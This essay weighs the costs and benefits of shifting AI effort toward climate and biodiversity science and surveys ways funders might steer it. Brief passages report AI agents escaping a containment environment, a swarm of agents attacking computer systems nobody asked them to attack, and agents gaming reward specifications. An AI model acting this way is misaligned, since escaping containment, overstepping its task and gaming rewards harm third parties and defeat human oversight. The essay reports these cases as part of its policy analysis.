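The other main argument about trade-offs is that if AI will soon be much better, perhaps scientists should wait for developers to improve it first. Cao, the former DeepMind scientist, thinks progress has roughly followed that order. He argues that AI for science took off only once models could reason and program reliably enough for work such as a biology experiment, where the AI has to propose a hypothesis, write code to analyse the results and trace what went wrong when they look odd.

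Falling prices are another reason to wait. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, a job that costs $1 million in AI use today will cost about $77,000 in a year's time.

Suppose a scientific problem needs ten years of work at today's pace, and in two years AI will make the work four times as fast. A team that waits for the better AI will finish in 2 + 10/4 = 4.5 years. A team that starts now will have eight years of work left when the better AI arrives, and will finish in 2 + 8/4 = 4 years. The first two years of work therefore bring the result forward by only six months.

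If the better AI arrives after *T* years and makes work *s* times as fast, starting now saves *T*/*s* years, so an early start is worth less the faster the future AI is. If it made the work 13 times as fast, two years of early effort would save only eight weeks. Someone considering a problem in pure mathematics might sensibly do something else in the meantime.

An early start is also better under the same formula when AI speeds up the whole project less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools have made engineering at AI companies 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because overall progress also depends on compute and other work. If the better AI makes our ten-year project only 1.2 times as fast, the team that starts now finishes in 8.7 years. The team that waits finishes in 10.3 years, later than if it had started now and never used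 the better AI.

| Assumption | Wait two years | Start now | Saved by starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes all the work 4 times as fast | 4.5 years | 4 years | 6 months |
| Same, but starting now delays that AI by 8 months | 4.5 years | 4.5 years | Nothing |
| Same, but all the early work is wasted | 4.5 years | 4.5 years | Nothing |
| AI makes the work only 1.2 times as fast | 10.3 years | 8.7 years | 20 months |
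| Six of the ten years are data collection that AI can't speed up | 9 years | 7 years | 2 years |

#### If the early effort slows general progress

If starting now delays the better AI by *d* years, the team finishes in 4 + 0.75*d* years. Starting now is no faster than waiting once the delay reaches eight months. By the earlier formula, a developer would have to give up about 70% of its compute to be delayed that long, far more than any single scientific project needs.

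But other people are waiting for the same AI. Suppose 100 other problems of equal value are each solved a day later for every day of delay. Starting now brings one problem forward by six months and pushes the other 100 back, so it is worthwhile only if the delay is shorter than about 1.8 days. That corresponds to about 0.9% of the developer's compute, or about 0.25% if less compute also slows the search for better methods. GenCast would easily pass this test, but a proposal to reserve 5% of a company's compute for one science would fail unless that science were worth far more than the others or the exercises also improved the general model. This assumes that delaying more capable AI is a loss, which some people dispute.

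#### If the early work is wasted

Early work sometimes turns out to be useless. A team that began translating a climate model out of Fortran by hand in 2024 would have seen AI agents do the same kind of job quickly in 2026. If a share *w* of the first two years' work has to be redone, the team finishes in 4 + 0.5*w* years. Even if all of it has to be redone, the team finishes no later than if it had waited, but it has spent two years' salaries on wasted work.

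Work on specialist models might be wasted if general-purpose models overtake them. IFP mentions the "bitter lesson" of machine learning, that general methods that use growing compute tend to beat specialised ones in the end, but replies that specialist models are useful in the meantime. They may also remain useful afterwards. Cao compares general-purpose models to the director of a laboratory and specialist models to its experts. An agent that can consult AlphaFold, for example, doesn't have to work out protein structures itself.

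An early result can also be worth more than the months it saves on its own project. If 50 other projects need it, getting it six months early helps all of them. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says that when choosing problems for DeepMind, he looks for those whose solution opens up whole new branches of research.

#### If data collection can't be sped up

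The case for waiting is weakest when a project needs new data. Suppose the ten years consist of six years of fieldwork, which AI can't speed up, and four years of analysis, which better AI can cut to one. A team that starts now will have the better AI by the time its fieldwork ends, so it finishes in seven years. A team that waits two years for the better AI before starting finishes in nine, so it gains nothing by waiting.

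AlphaFold depended on biologists who hadn't waited for better computers. Hassabis says it learned from about 150,000 protein structures, which biologists had worked out over 30 to 40 years with very expensive equipment, and that this was "just about enough". If they had stopped in 1990 to wait, DeepMind would have had too little data to train it.

Some data also can't be collected later. Butterflies alive in 2027 can't be counted in 2029, and a species that dies out before it is surveyed may leave no record. Fieldwork uses hardly any chips, so it doesn't slow general AI. A funder can therefore often pay for field crews and archives now and leave most of the model training until computing is cheaper.

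## Whether shifting effort to science makes the long run safer

If moving chips and researchers to ecology delays more capable AI by a few days, everyone waiting for that AI loses a little. But some people would welcome the delay because they think companies are improving AI faster than anyone is learning to control it. They might support moving AI effort toward climate or biodiversity even if it did little for either field.

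### Changing the order of inventions

This view rests on differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, or slowing the dangerous ones. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, proposed it because he doubted that bans would work. If a technology is profitable and needs no rare materials or large factories, someone will probably build it. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but not for a weapon that copies itself and spreads, because a single breach could be fatal. Bostrom thought governments had more influence over the order in which technologies arrive than over whether they arrive. For example, governments could promote vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

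In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea for research funders and regulators, using clean energy as their model case. Solar panels replace a harmful technology. Other protective technologies make the harmful one safer, as carbon capture does for a coal plant, or defend people against it, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.

Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, uses solar panels to show why early support can matter so much. In a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*, he notes that their price has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. After ten doublings, a panel costs about 11% of its original price (0.8^10). Early buyers of expensive panels therefore helped solar power become competitive with coal sooner.

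Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version that focuses on defence. According to IFP's summary of his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, new technologies could lead to disaster, but so could responses that weaken democracy or concentrate power. He therefore wants a broad research programme on defensive technologies that doesn't rely on central control.

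IFP accepts Buterin's basic logic in its essay *Preparing for Launch* (2025) and applies it to science. It argues that AI doesn't automatically solve the most important problems first, since companies have little reason to develop treatments they can't patent or to repeat other people's experiments. Governments can change the order, for instance by opening up scientific data that nobody can currently use to train AI.

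IFP also criticises the original idea for considering only the risks of new technologies. It cites a list of achievable medical advances, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. IFP wants more AI effort to go to science and defence, but also wants the United States to keep its lead in AI. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, among the technologies worth having early, because it could help with other dangers. People can therefore support differential technology development without wanting to slow AI down.

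### Tools instead of general AI

The strongest case for combining the two comes from Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), he argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is at once autonomous, general and smarter than people. AI with only one of these features worries him much less. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go better than any person but can't do anything else.

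In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre says that physics doesn't need an AI physicist, because it already has human ones who could use better tools, such as specialist science models. He admits that cures for some diseases would take longer this way and calls this a real drawback. But if general AI turns out to have benefits that tools can't provide, people can still build it later, once they know how to do so safely. They may not be able to recover from building it too early.

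If Aguirre is right, society can have most of the vaccines and weather forecasts without the most dangerous kind of AI. AlphaFold and the hurricane models support his view, but the agents that translated an ocean model ran on general-purpose AI, and DeepMind now bases much of its science work on Gemini. Aguirre would allow general models at about human level if people stayed closely involved in the models' work. But he was writing about the models of early 2025, and it's unclear how many of today's leading models he would still consider tools.

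### The skills that speed up AI

Programming and AI research differ from other uses of AI because they help companies build better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. METR, a non-profit evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). An earlier estimate of the speedup at AI companies was only 1.15 to 1.2 times.

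Because of this feedback, moving engineers from a coding agent to soil science should slow AI development somewhat, while moving them from an advertising project would have little effect on its pace.

AI companies are now openly negotiating how fast to develop AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, laboratories would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Neither man said where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

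The same day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for a law that would make companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one. He recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has so far adopted only 14. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls this wholly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models will follow once AI starts improving itself in earnest, in which case the waits would add up to at most 84 days.

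Moving effort to science would slow AI much less than these waits would. By the earlier estimate of how far losing compute sets a developer back, a company would have to give up about 7% of its compute to fall 14 days behind, and between a quarter and just over a third to fall 60 to 90 days behind. No weather or biodiversity model needs nearly that much. Losing its best researchers might slow a company more, but few proposals involve enough of them to matter. Campaigning for a waiting period would make more sense for someone whose main aim is to slow AI.

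The two approaches could still work together. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may use a new model for safety and security work during the 14-day waiting period, which is differential technology development on a small scale. The commitment rules out only research aimed at making future models more capable, so the company could also use the new model for climate or ecology work during that time.

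### What a delay has to achieve

Whether slower AI development helps depends on how people use the extra time. Amodei believes another year or two of work on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. He still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Suppose a one-year delay also postpones all the medical advances on IFP's list by a year, and 3.6 million people die as a result. If we consider only a catastrophe that kills everyone, about 8.3 billion people, the delay must reduce the chance of that catastrophe by more than about 0.04 percentage points to save more lives than are lost.

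Sandberg argues that delaying safe superintelligence could also leave people exposed for longer to pandemics and other threats it might protect them from. If those threats have a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year, the delay has to reduce the risk from AI by more than about 0.14 percentage points to make people safer overall.

That threshold is easy to meet for anyone who thinks the risk from AI is several percent and that a year of safety work would help. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that the year would be wasted, would expect the delay only to cause deaths. The calculation is also for a full year's delay, whereas a typical science project would delay AI by minutes or days.

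### Science that could help make weapons

A scientific tool can be dangerous without being autonomous or general. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why we should build AI tools not AI replacements with Anthony Aguirre*, Aguirre points out that someone who wants chemical weapons today has to find chemists willing to help, and that a capable AI tool could replace them. Once developers release a model for anyone to modify, users can usually remove its safeguards. He therefore argues for limits on access and legal liability in addition to purpose-built tools.

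Biology is the most worrying case. Many researchers want a model that can identify which mutations make a virus spread more easily. Such a model could help a vaccine team prepare for the next variant, but also help someone make the virus more contagious. Sandberg expects AI-assisted genomics and automated laboratories to make more people capable of dangerous work.

Whether defenders can keep up depends on the field. When AI finds a flaw in software, programmers can often fix it quickly, so IFP thinks speeding up defence may be enough in cybersecurity. It considers parts of biosecurity harder to defend, because a deadly virus could spread faster than governments can distribute vaccines or install virus-killing lamps. IFP therefore also wants to restrict some biological capabilities, for instance by having companies that make DNA to order check who their customers are and what sequences they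 want.

Unlike biology, climate science and ecology offer little to someone planning mass murder, who would gain little from better rainfall forecasts or beetle counts. An international treaty has prohibited severe military weather modification since 1977, and Sandberg says nobody has yet made it militarily useful.

There are some exceptions. A better climate model might give one government the confidence to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere without consulting other countries. Ecologists also study viruses in wild animals, and a model that predicts which of these viruses could infect people poses the same risks as other pathogen research. A funder can usually identify such projects in advance and have a biosecurity specialist review them.

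### When the tool becomes a scientist

Many current proposals to use AI in science are for agents that read papers, form hypotheses, write code, run experiments and decide what to do next, rather than for narrow tools. An agent that can do all this in ecology has most of the skills it would need for AI research, which also consists largely of reading, coding and experimenting. In the training experiments on small models, practice on science questions made the models better at mathematics too. Paying a company to build an autonomous ecologist may therefore speed up general AI, even though the money counts as support for ecology.

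| Project | Could it help someone cause mass harm? | Would it speed up AI itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Weather or climate emulator | Hardly | Hardly |
| Software that identifies species | Hardly, though it could help poachers | Hardly |
| Detection of new pathogens | Somewhat, but it mainly helps defenders | Hardly |
| Design of new DNA or proteins | Yes, in the wrong hands | Hardly |
| Autonomous AI scientist | Yes, if it can work on pathogens or toxins | Probably |
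| Coding agent | Yes, through cyberattacks | Yes |

Aguirre proposes combining AI systems so that none is both highly general and highly capable. A general model of modest ability could pass questions to a specialist climate model, while a scientist approved each important step. This would keep people in control, but it would be slower than letting an agent work through the night, and competing research groups would be tempted to drop the approvals.

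Sandberg adds that differential technology development works best for technologies with direct, predictable effects and is harder to apply to general-purpose ones. It is therefore easier to apply to a flood model, which has a specific use, than to an AI scientist, whose possible uses nobody can fully list.

### What rivals would do

If one laboratory moves effort from coding to climate, its rivals may take the lead. According to Parekh, Amodei says that the American laboratories are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and slows down by six. A rival will reach the same capability three months later than the leader would have, so the world gains three months, not six. If that rival is less careful, the risk could go up. OpenAI makes a similar argument for shared rules. It says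 that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its containment environment, hurt its competitive position.

Caution is difficult when many people can act alone. Suppose ten laboratories independently consider building something dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding it is safe. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

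Sandberg notes that protective work benefits from the same arithmetic. If ten funders each have a 10% chance of recognising a good vaccine project, the chance that at least one pays for it is also about 65%. A single funder may be enough to speed up a protective technology, whereas holding back a dangerous one requires nearly everyone to cooperate. A foundation with limited influence therefore has a good reason to fund useful science directly rather than rely on slowing others down.

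Past attempts to restrict technologies suggest that an agreement among AI companies would be difficult but not hopeless. Sandberg finds that bans work better when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one authority makes the decisions. The most advanced AI needs huge data centres, which inspectors could find, but many people want it and no single authority controls it.

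### Ranking climate against other long-term priorities

The same money could go to AI safety or pandemic defence. Bostrom's rule of thumb for such choices, "maxipok", is to maximise the chance that humanity avoids extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He warns that people otherwise tend to spread their efforts over projects that feel good.

The argument for putting AI safety first is that the danger could be extreme and close, and few people work on it. Amodei describes a recent incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2025, IFP estimated that technical research on AI safety received roughly $100 million a year. Taking $10 million from it to pay for a climate model would cut the field's budget by a tenth, whereas taking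 the same sum from the hundreds of billions that companies spend on data centres would make almost no difference.

One reply is that AI safety is becoming less neglected. Parekh reports that Anthropic alone is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. Also, nobody knows how much another $10 million would reduce the risk. And scientists who study clouds can't easily retrain as alignment specialists.

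Pandemic defence is useful whatever happens with AI. Bostrom points out that measures that protect against an engineered plague also help with ordinary epidemics. The US government's Operation Warp Speed showed how much a determined funder can achieve. IFP says it helped produce a COVID-19 vaccine in nine months, more than ten times as fast as usual. The main weakness of this option is that a lack of AI may not be what holds pandemic defence back. Testing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine take time even when scientists design it in a day. Some research on pathogens also creates the danger it is meant to prevent.

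Climate change and species loss are already doing harm, and species loss is permanent. A hotter world may also have more wars and weaker governments, which would make every other danger harder to manage. IFP adds that people are bad at predicting which technologies will matter, so today's problems may turn out to be the most important ones. Those who favour the other causes reply that climate change probably won't wipe out humanity by itself, that work on it already gets far more money, and that slow construction and politics hold back emissions cuts more than a lack of AI does.

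How AI safety ranks against climate projects depends heavily on how someone counts future people. Suppose a $10 million grant for AI safety reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million. That saves about 8,300 lives on average among people alive today. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, the grant saves another million on average, and very few climate projects could match that for the same money. But one in a million is a guess. If the true figure is one in a billion, the same grant saves about eight people alive today and a thousand future ones.

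A foundation that cares about the distant future and is free to support any cause has good reason to consider AI safety and pandemic defence before AI for climate. Few environment ministries have that choice, and a ranking of existential risks doesn't much help a ministry choosing between AI for climate and another road or climate project.

### When a shift toward science lowers risk

A shift toward science is most likely to make the long run safer if the effort comes from work that speeds up AI itself, such as coding agents. The shift should fund data, specialist models or scientists rather than an autonomous researcher with general skills. The field should be of little use to people who want to build weapons; otherwise, defences and limits on access need to come first. Rivals must also be unable or unwilling to replace the effort diverted from speeding up AI, which for a large shift probably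 requires an enforceable agreement.

Moving ten engineers from a coding agent to a flood-warning model would meet most of these conditions, though ten engineers are too few to slow AI noticeably. Moving ten safety researchers to an autonomous biology laboratory would probably increase the risk. Most climate and biodiversity proposals are too small to change the long-term risk from AI, so a funder should judge them by what they would do for the science.

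## Ways to move AI effort, and whether they work

A funder that has found a worthwhile climate or biodiversity project still has to get researchers, chips or data work devoted to it. Few funders can direct an AI company, but they can make a scientific problem easier to work on, make success at it more visible, or pay for the work. In the best-documented case, AlphaFold, DeepMind chose the problem itself but relied on an archive and a contest that others had kept going for decades, largely with public money.

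### The archive behind AlphaFold

In 1971, biologists founded the Protein Data Bank, a free archive of protein structures worked out by experiment. Berman and Burley, in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, describe how it grew. Laboratories contributed voluntarily at first, and by the 1980s it was clear that valuable data would be lost. Fred Richards and his colleagues petitioned for a rule requiring anyone who published a structure to deposit it. The International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines in 1989, and most journals eventually required a deposit. The archive had 10,000 structures by 1999, 100,000 by 2014 and more than 230,000 by early 2025.

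Running the archive costs very little compared with filling it. In *A new golden age of discovery*, a Google DeepMind essay, Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) write that working out one structure with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000. Berman and Burley, who work at the archive's American data centre, estimate that replacing the 214,070 structures the archive held in 2023 would cost about $21 billion, or $98,000 each. Adding a structure cost about $420, and keeping it cost about $10 a year. The American centre's federal grants for checking, storing and distributing the data came to about $7.5 million that year.

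DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 150,000 of these structures, which it got for free. Replacing them at $98,000 each would cost nearly $15 billion.

The data were also unusually clean. Professional curators check each entry, and since 2008 anyone who deposits an X-ray structure has also had to submit the measurements behind it. Griffin and colleagues contrast this with genomics, where many researchers must deposit their raw sequences but follow inconsistent standards, so others often have to reprocess the data before using them.

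### The contest

In 1994, John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years. The organisers find proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet released. They give the teams only the amino acid sequences, collect the predicted structures and compare them with the real ones. A team can't train its program on the answers or report only the proteins it did well on.

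The main score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how much of the protein the prediction places close to its true position. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as good as an experiment. In 2018, the first version of AlphaFold won with a median of 58.9 on the hardest proteins. In 2020, the second version scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall.

No public funder had asked DeepMind to work on proteins. Hassabis had first heard about protein folding from a friend when he was a student. The archive made the problem cheap to attempt, and the contest let a company prove it had succeeded. Griffin and colleagues say DeepMind often finds problems that would suit AI but has to put them aside because some of the inputs don't exist yet. A funder can therefore attract a company to a problem by supplying the missing inputs.

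The story is less encouraging about speed, since AlphaFold's success came 49 years after the archive was founded. It is also a success story, and nobody writes histories of the datasets that led nowhere. Griffin and colleagues admit that people often can't tell in advance which datasets will matter. However, the Protein Data Bank would have been worth its cost without AlphaFold. It held structures for about 88% of the targets of 171 small-molecule drugs that US regulators approved from 2010 to 2018. A funder should prefer an archive that scientists will use even if it never leads to an AI model.

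### Environmental problems with an archive and a test

Several climate and biodiversity problems have half of what AlphaFold had, so a funder needs to know which half is missing.

| Problem | Archive | Fair test |
|---|---|---|
| Weather up to two weeks ahead | ERA5, hourly since 1940 | New weather every day |
| Weather two weeks to two months ahead | ERA5, but with far fewer independent examples | Results within two months |
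| Climate late this century | Simulations | None, except comparison with other models |
| Identifying species | Hundreds of millions of labelled images | New pictures that experts have labelled |
| Where species live | Billions of sightings, mostly from well-visited places | Surveys of randomly chosen places, if someone pays for them |
| Which species interact | Millions of records, but hardly any of interactions that don't happen | Slow fieldwork |

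Forecasts two weeks to two months ahead look like the best candidate on the climate side. IFP's essay on AlphaFold-like models says that current forecasts do badly at this range because the weather then depends on complicated links between the atmosphere and the ocean, and between layers of the atmosphere. AI might learn those links, and a contest could score the forecasts within two months. Training data are limited, though, because 40 years of records cover about 14,600 days but only 480 months. IFP also warns that fitting a physics-based model to observations, as was done for the ERA5 dataset, can produce data that break conservation laws, and an AI model may learn those errors.

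A funder could copy CASP directly for biodiversity. Organisers would put cameras at 200 randomly chosen forest sites and keep the pictures secret for a year while teams predicted which species would appear at each site. At the prices in the earlier camera example, a round would cost about $205,000. Afterwards the organisers would release the pictures, so each round would also add records from places people rarely visit. Cameras miss fungi and most insects, which would need a different test.

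IFP suggests that funders decide what to pay for based on why data are missing. If the data exist but are scattered, funders should pay for common standards and a repository. If laboratories could produce the data with routine experiments, automation may help. If nobody can yet measure the thing, they should fund new instruments. Much biodiversity research belongs in the first group. Griffin and colleagues mention biodiversity datasets that go unused because their licences are too restrictive, and renegotiating a licence could cost less than a field season.

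Someone also has to clean the records. IFP points out that funders often require scientists to publish their data but rarely give them guidelines or extra staff to do it. It recommends paying for data managers and for focused research organisations, which are non-profits set up to build one tool or dataset that companies and universities have little reason to build. One of these organisations works on Lean, the language that made it possible to check the recent AI proofs.

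### Benchmarks

Developers of general-purpose models also work to improve test scores. They run a new model on a benchmark, see which kinds of question it gets wrong, add training material of that kind and try again. Griffin and colleagues report that DeepMind's weather team worked this way. The team began with a few variables, such as surface temperature, and made small changes that improved the score. It waited until the model was fairly good before checking it against more than 1,300 measures and then on practical tasks, such as predicting a cyclone's path.

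The rule used to score forecasts affects what kind of model gets built. Suppose a forecast gets a storm exactly right except that it places it 50 kilometres too far east. Many rules penalise it twice, once for predicting rain where none fell and once for missing the rain that did fall. A vague forecast of some rain across the whole region loses fewer points, even though it is much less useful to someone deciding whether to evacuate. Anyone who commissions a climate benchmark therefore needs to involve people who use forecasts.

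*Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025), another essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes that the US government commission benchmarks to steer AI effort. It argues that companies favour tests that improve their products and academics favour tests that suit publication, so nobody measures some of the AI skills the public needs most. A small federal office would choose neglected problems, pay outside groups to build the tests and publish a league table of the results. Suggested subjects include carbon-capture materials and catalysts for making hydrogen.

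The essay budgets $5 million for each benchmark. Five benchmarks in the first year would cost $25 million, and staff, workshops and experts would cost another $25 million. In its main example, the office would first pay for a shared dataset of past drug trials, then challenge AI developers to predict from early data which drugs will pass the final trials. Producing the dataset would be harder than running the challenge, and the same would be true of a soil benchmark.

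The Institute for Progress argues that benchmarks work, pointing out that scores rise once a test becomes popular. When FrontierMath, a set of research mathematics problems, launched in 2024, no model scored above 2%. The best had reached 25% by August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since come close to a perfect score. But developers were improving their models at mathematics anyway, so these figures don't show how much the benchmark contributed. A better check would be to introduce a benchmark in one neglected subject and see whether scores there rise faster than in a similar subject without one. The institute's essay would count companies' use of a benchmark as a sign of success, which is easy to observe but doesn't show that any science has improved.

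*How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2026) argues that benchmarks steer science whether or not anyone intends it. Scientists write test problems, developers improve their models on those problems, and the models become better research assistants in the fields the tests cover, while fields without tests fall behind. Reviewers usually check whether a benchmark problem is valid, meaning roughly that it measures what it is supposed to. Spelda and Stritecky think reviewers should also ask what kinds of research the problem will make models better at.

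They advise choosing benchmarks on which a model's score is hard to predict from its scores on existing ones. If the best models at mathematics were always the best at an ecology test too, developers would have little reason to do anything special for ecology. *LabBench* looks promising by this standard, because GPT-6 Astra's score on FrontierMath did not predict how poorly it would do at laboratory decisions. The rule isn't enough by itself, though, because a badly written test would also produce unpredictable scores.

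Popular benchmarks might influence not only developers but also where funders put their money. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calls this plausible, but it studies the question with a simulation in which language models play companies, regulators and funders, so it offers hypotheses more than evidence. The paper focuses on whether to publish a benchmark's questions. Publishing them lets scientists find mistakes, but the questions can then end up in a model's training data. CASP avoids this problem by using new proteins each time, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the same kind of forward-looking test for AI systems that do research.

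### Prizes and grants

A prize can be an inducement prize, which is an offer to pay whoever solves a problem, or a recognition prize, such as a Nobel, which rewards work already done.

There is little evidence on whether inducement prizes work. A Rethink Priorities review found only one study that established a causal effect on innovation, and it concerned patents in England in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Recognition prizes have better evidence. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) compared prizewinning topics with similar topics that had won nothing. It found that in the five to ten years after the prize, the winning topics produced 40% more papers and attracted 37% more newcomers, and that extra funding didn't explain the difference. But prize committees probably tend to choose topics that are already about to grow,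 and matching can't fully remove that effect.

The best-known competition for environmental AI is the Bezos Earth Fund's AI for Climate and Nature Grand Challenge, worth up to $100 million over three rounds. It works mainly as a grant competition, paying teams to carry out proposals rather than for solving a problem. In May 2025, the Bezos Earth Fund (2025) made the first grants, giving 24 teams $50,000 each to develop their ideas. That October, the Bezos Earth Fund (2025) announced 15 larger awards of up to $2 million each, bringing the total committed so far to about $31 million.

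Seven of the 15 larger awards concern wildlife and ecosystems. They include sound recorders that detect poachers, automatic identification of plants, and maps of coral reefs that may survive warming. Five concern food, including work on cultivated meat and on cutting methane from cattle. The other three are for charging electric cars when the grid has spare renewable power, forecasting weather in Africa, and predicting how much carbon the ocean could absorb.

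These projects appear to have no published results yet. The larger grants last two years, so most results should come in late 2027. The fund could learn a lot by comparing the winners with teams that received only the first $50,000, since both groups impressed the judges.

*Multiplying the impact of climate and nature solutions using AI*, by Luminary Labs, the firm that ran the first phase, reports that phase's results as the number of people it attracted. More than 1,000 organisations from 94 countries submitted proposals, and over 180 experts helped to review them. This shows that plenty of people want to do such work, but it also means that most applicants got nothing. If there were 500 proposals and each took one person four weeks, together they took about 40 years of work. At $100,000 a year, that is $4 million, or about an eighth of the money awarded.

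The fund may also have concentrated on the wrong input. Bezos Earth Fund's *AI for Climate & Nature Workshop* reports on a 2023 meeting of 58 specialists that helped shape the fund's plans. It identifies the need for accessible, comprehensive data as the main constraint on innovation. Some winners, including a network that tracks birds in Latin America, will gather new data. But judging by the fund's short descriptions, none of the 15 projects is mainly a shared data archive.

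AI is a small part of what the fund does. Lake (2026) reports in *Jeff Bezos promised $10 billion for climate and nature by 2030* that the fund had granted about $2.4 billion by late September 2026. In November it announced more than $100 million for the Amazon rainforest alone, as much as the entire AI challenge. The largest share, $46 million, will protect forests and Indigenous lands, while AI and satellites will help spot changes in the forest.

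The length of a grant may matter as much as its size. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked academics in the United States how hypothetical grants would change their plans. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not others, more willing to take risks. Both longer and larger grants made researchers less concerned with speed. Survey answers don't always match behavior, but these suggest that a two-year grant to a young ecologist without tenure will mostly produce safe, quick work.

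### Public compute

Governments can also let scientists use publicly funded chips for free. IFP lists several American examples, including a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, and Derecho, a supercomputer at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Reserving part of such a machine for basic science protects projects that would be outbid if the time were sold to the highest bidder.

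A public facility with 1,000 of the Nvidia chips described earlier could train many specialist models, but it would be too small to compete with the leading companies. Renting the chips would cost about $17.5 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. They would take around seven months to train the DNA model Evo 2. In a year, they could train more than 2,000 weather models the size of GenCast, assuming they are comparable to the chips GenCast was trained on. A frontier training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take them eight years.

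IFP says nobody really knows how much compute such models need, and recommends asking scientists before building anything. Renting is safer than building while demand is uncertain. Griffin and colleagues add that universities and public institutes often lack the engineers to run a large cluster, so part of the budget has to go to salaries. Free chips won't do much for soil ecologists, who are short of measurements, but they could help climate modellers a lot, for example by running the unusual ocean simulations that might help train an emulator to predict how a warmer world behaves.

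### Promises to buy a result

When a useful result has no customer, a funder can create one by promising to pay a fixed price for something that meets a written standard. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in this way to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Frontier, the coalition that Anthropic joined, makes similar promises to companies that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

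Suppose a group of African weather services needs rainfall forecasts for the month ahead, and a funder promises to pay for a model only if it works. A team thinks that trying to build one would cost $5 million and have a 40% chance of success. It will try only if the promised payment is more than $12.5 million, because 40% of $12.5 million is $5 million. On average the funder spends about the same as it would on a grant, but it pays nothing if the team fails. The team has to find the $5 million first and may lose it all, a risk that a large company can bear but a university department usually can't.

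The vaccine programme is weak evidence for this use, because manufacturers already had suitable vaccines at a late stage of development. A purchase promise works well for getting a nearly finished product made in quantity, but is less proven as a way to start research. AI adds a new difficulty because the cost of the work falls so fast. A payment that looks fair today could be far too generous in three years, when an ordinary agent may be able to do the job in a week, so a sensible contract would reduce the payment over time.

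The standard has to be hard to cheat. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents are particularly good at finding ways to earn a reward in a simulation without achieving the real aim. The weather services should pay for forecasts that match their own rain gauges over a full season, rather than for a high score on simulated rain.

### The companies' own science teams

The companies have their own scientists, but by late 2026 they had shifted most of their scientific work toward general tools, as the breakup of the AlphaFold team showed. DeepMind still builds some specialist models, such as the one that tracks hurricanes, where there are good data and a good way to test the results.

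An outside institute can influence these teams by offering something they lack. Griffin and colleagues say that AI laboratories often need scientists to judge what their models produce. The Francis Crick Institute in London ran laboratory tests on proteins that DeepMind designed. A Swiss university supplied the simulator that DeepMind used to train an AI to control the hot gas in a fusion reactor. An ecological institute with field crews and thirty years of records has a lot to bargain with.

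The institute should settle the terms before handing over its records, including who owns the results and whether anyone may publish them. It should also plan for the possibility that the company will lose interest. When DeepMind dissolved the AlphaFold team, biologists kept access to the database of 200 million predicted structures because DeepMind had built it with a European public institute and had released AlphaFold 2's code. The institute would not have that protection if everything stayed on the company's servers.

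### Whether steering is realistic

Many people who accept all this still think steering AI effort is unrealistic, because companies go where the revenue is and public funding is tiny beside corporate spending. The whole $50 million benchmark programme equals about 35 minutes of the four biggest spenders' expected spending on data centres in 2026.

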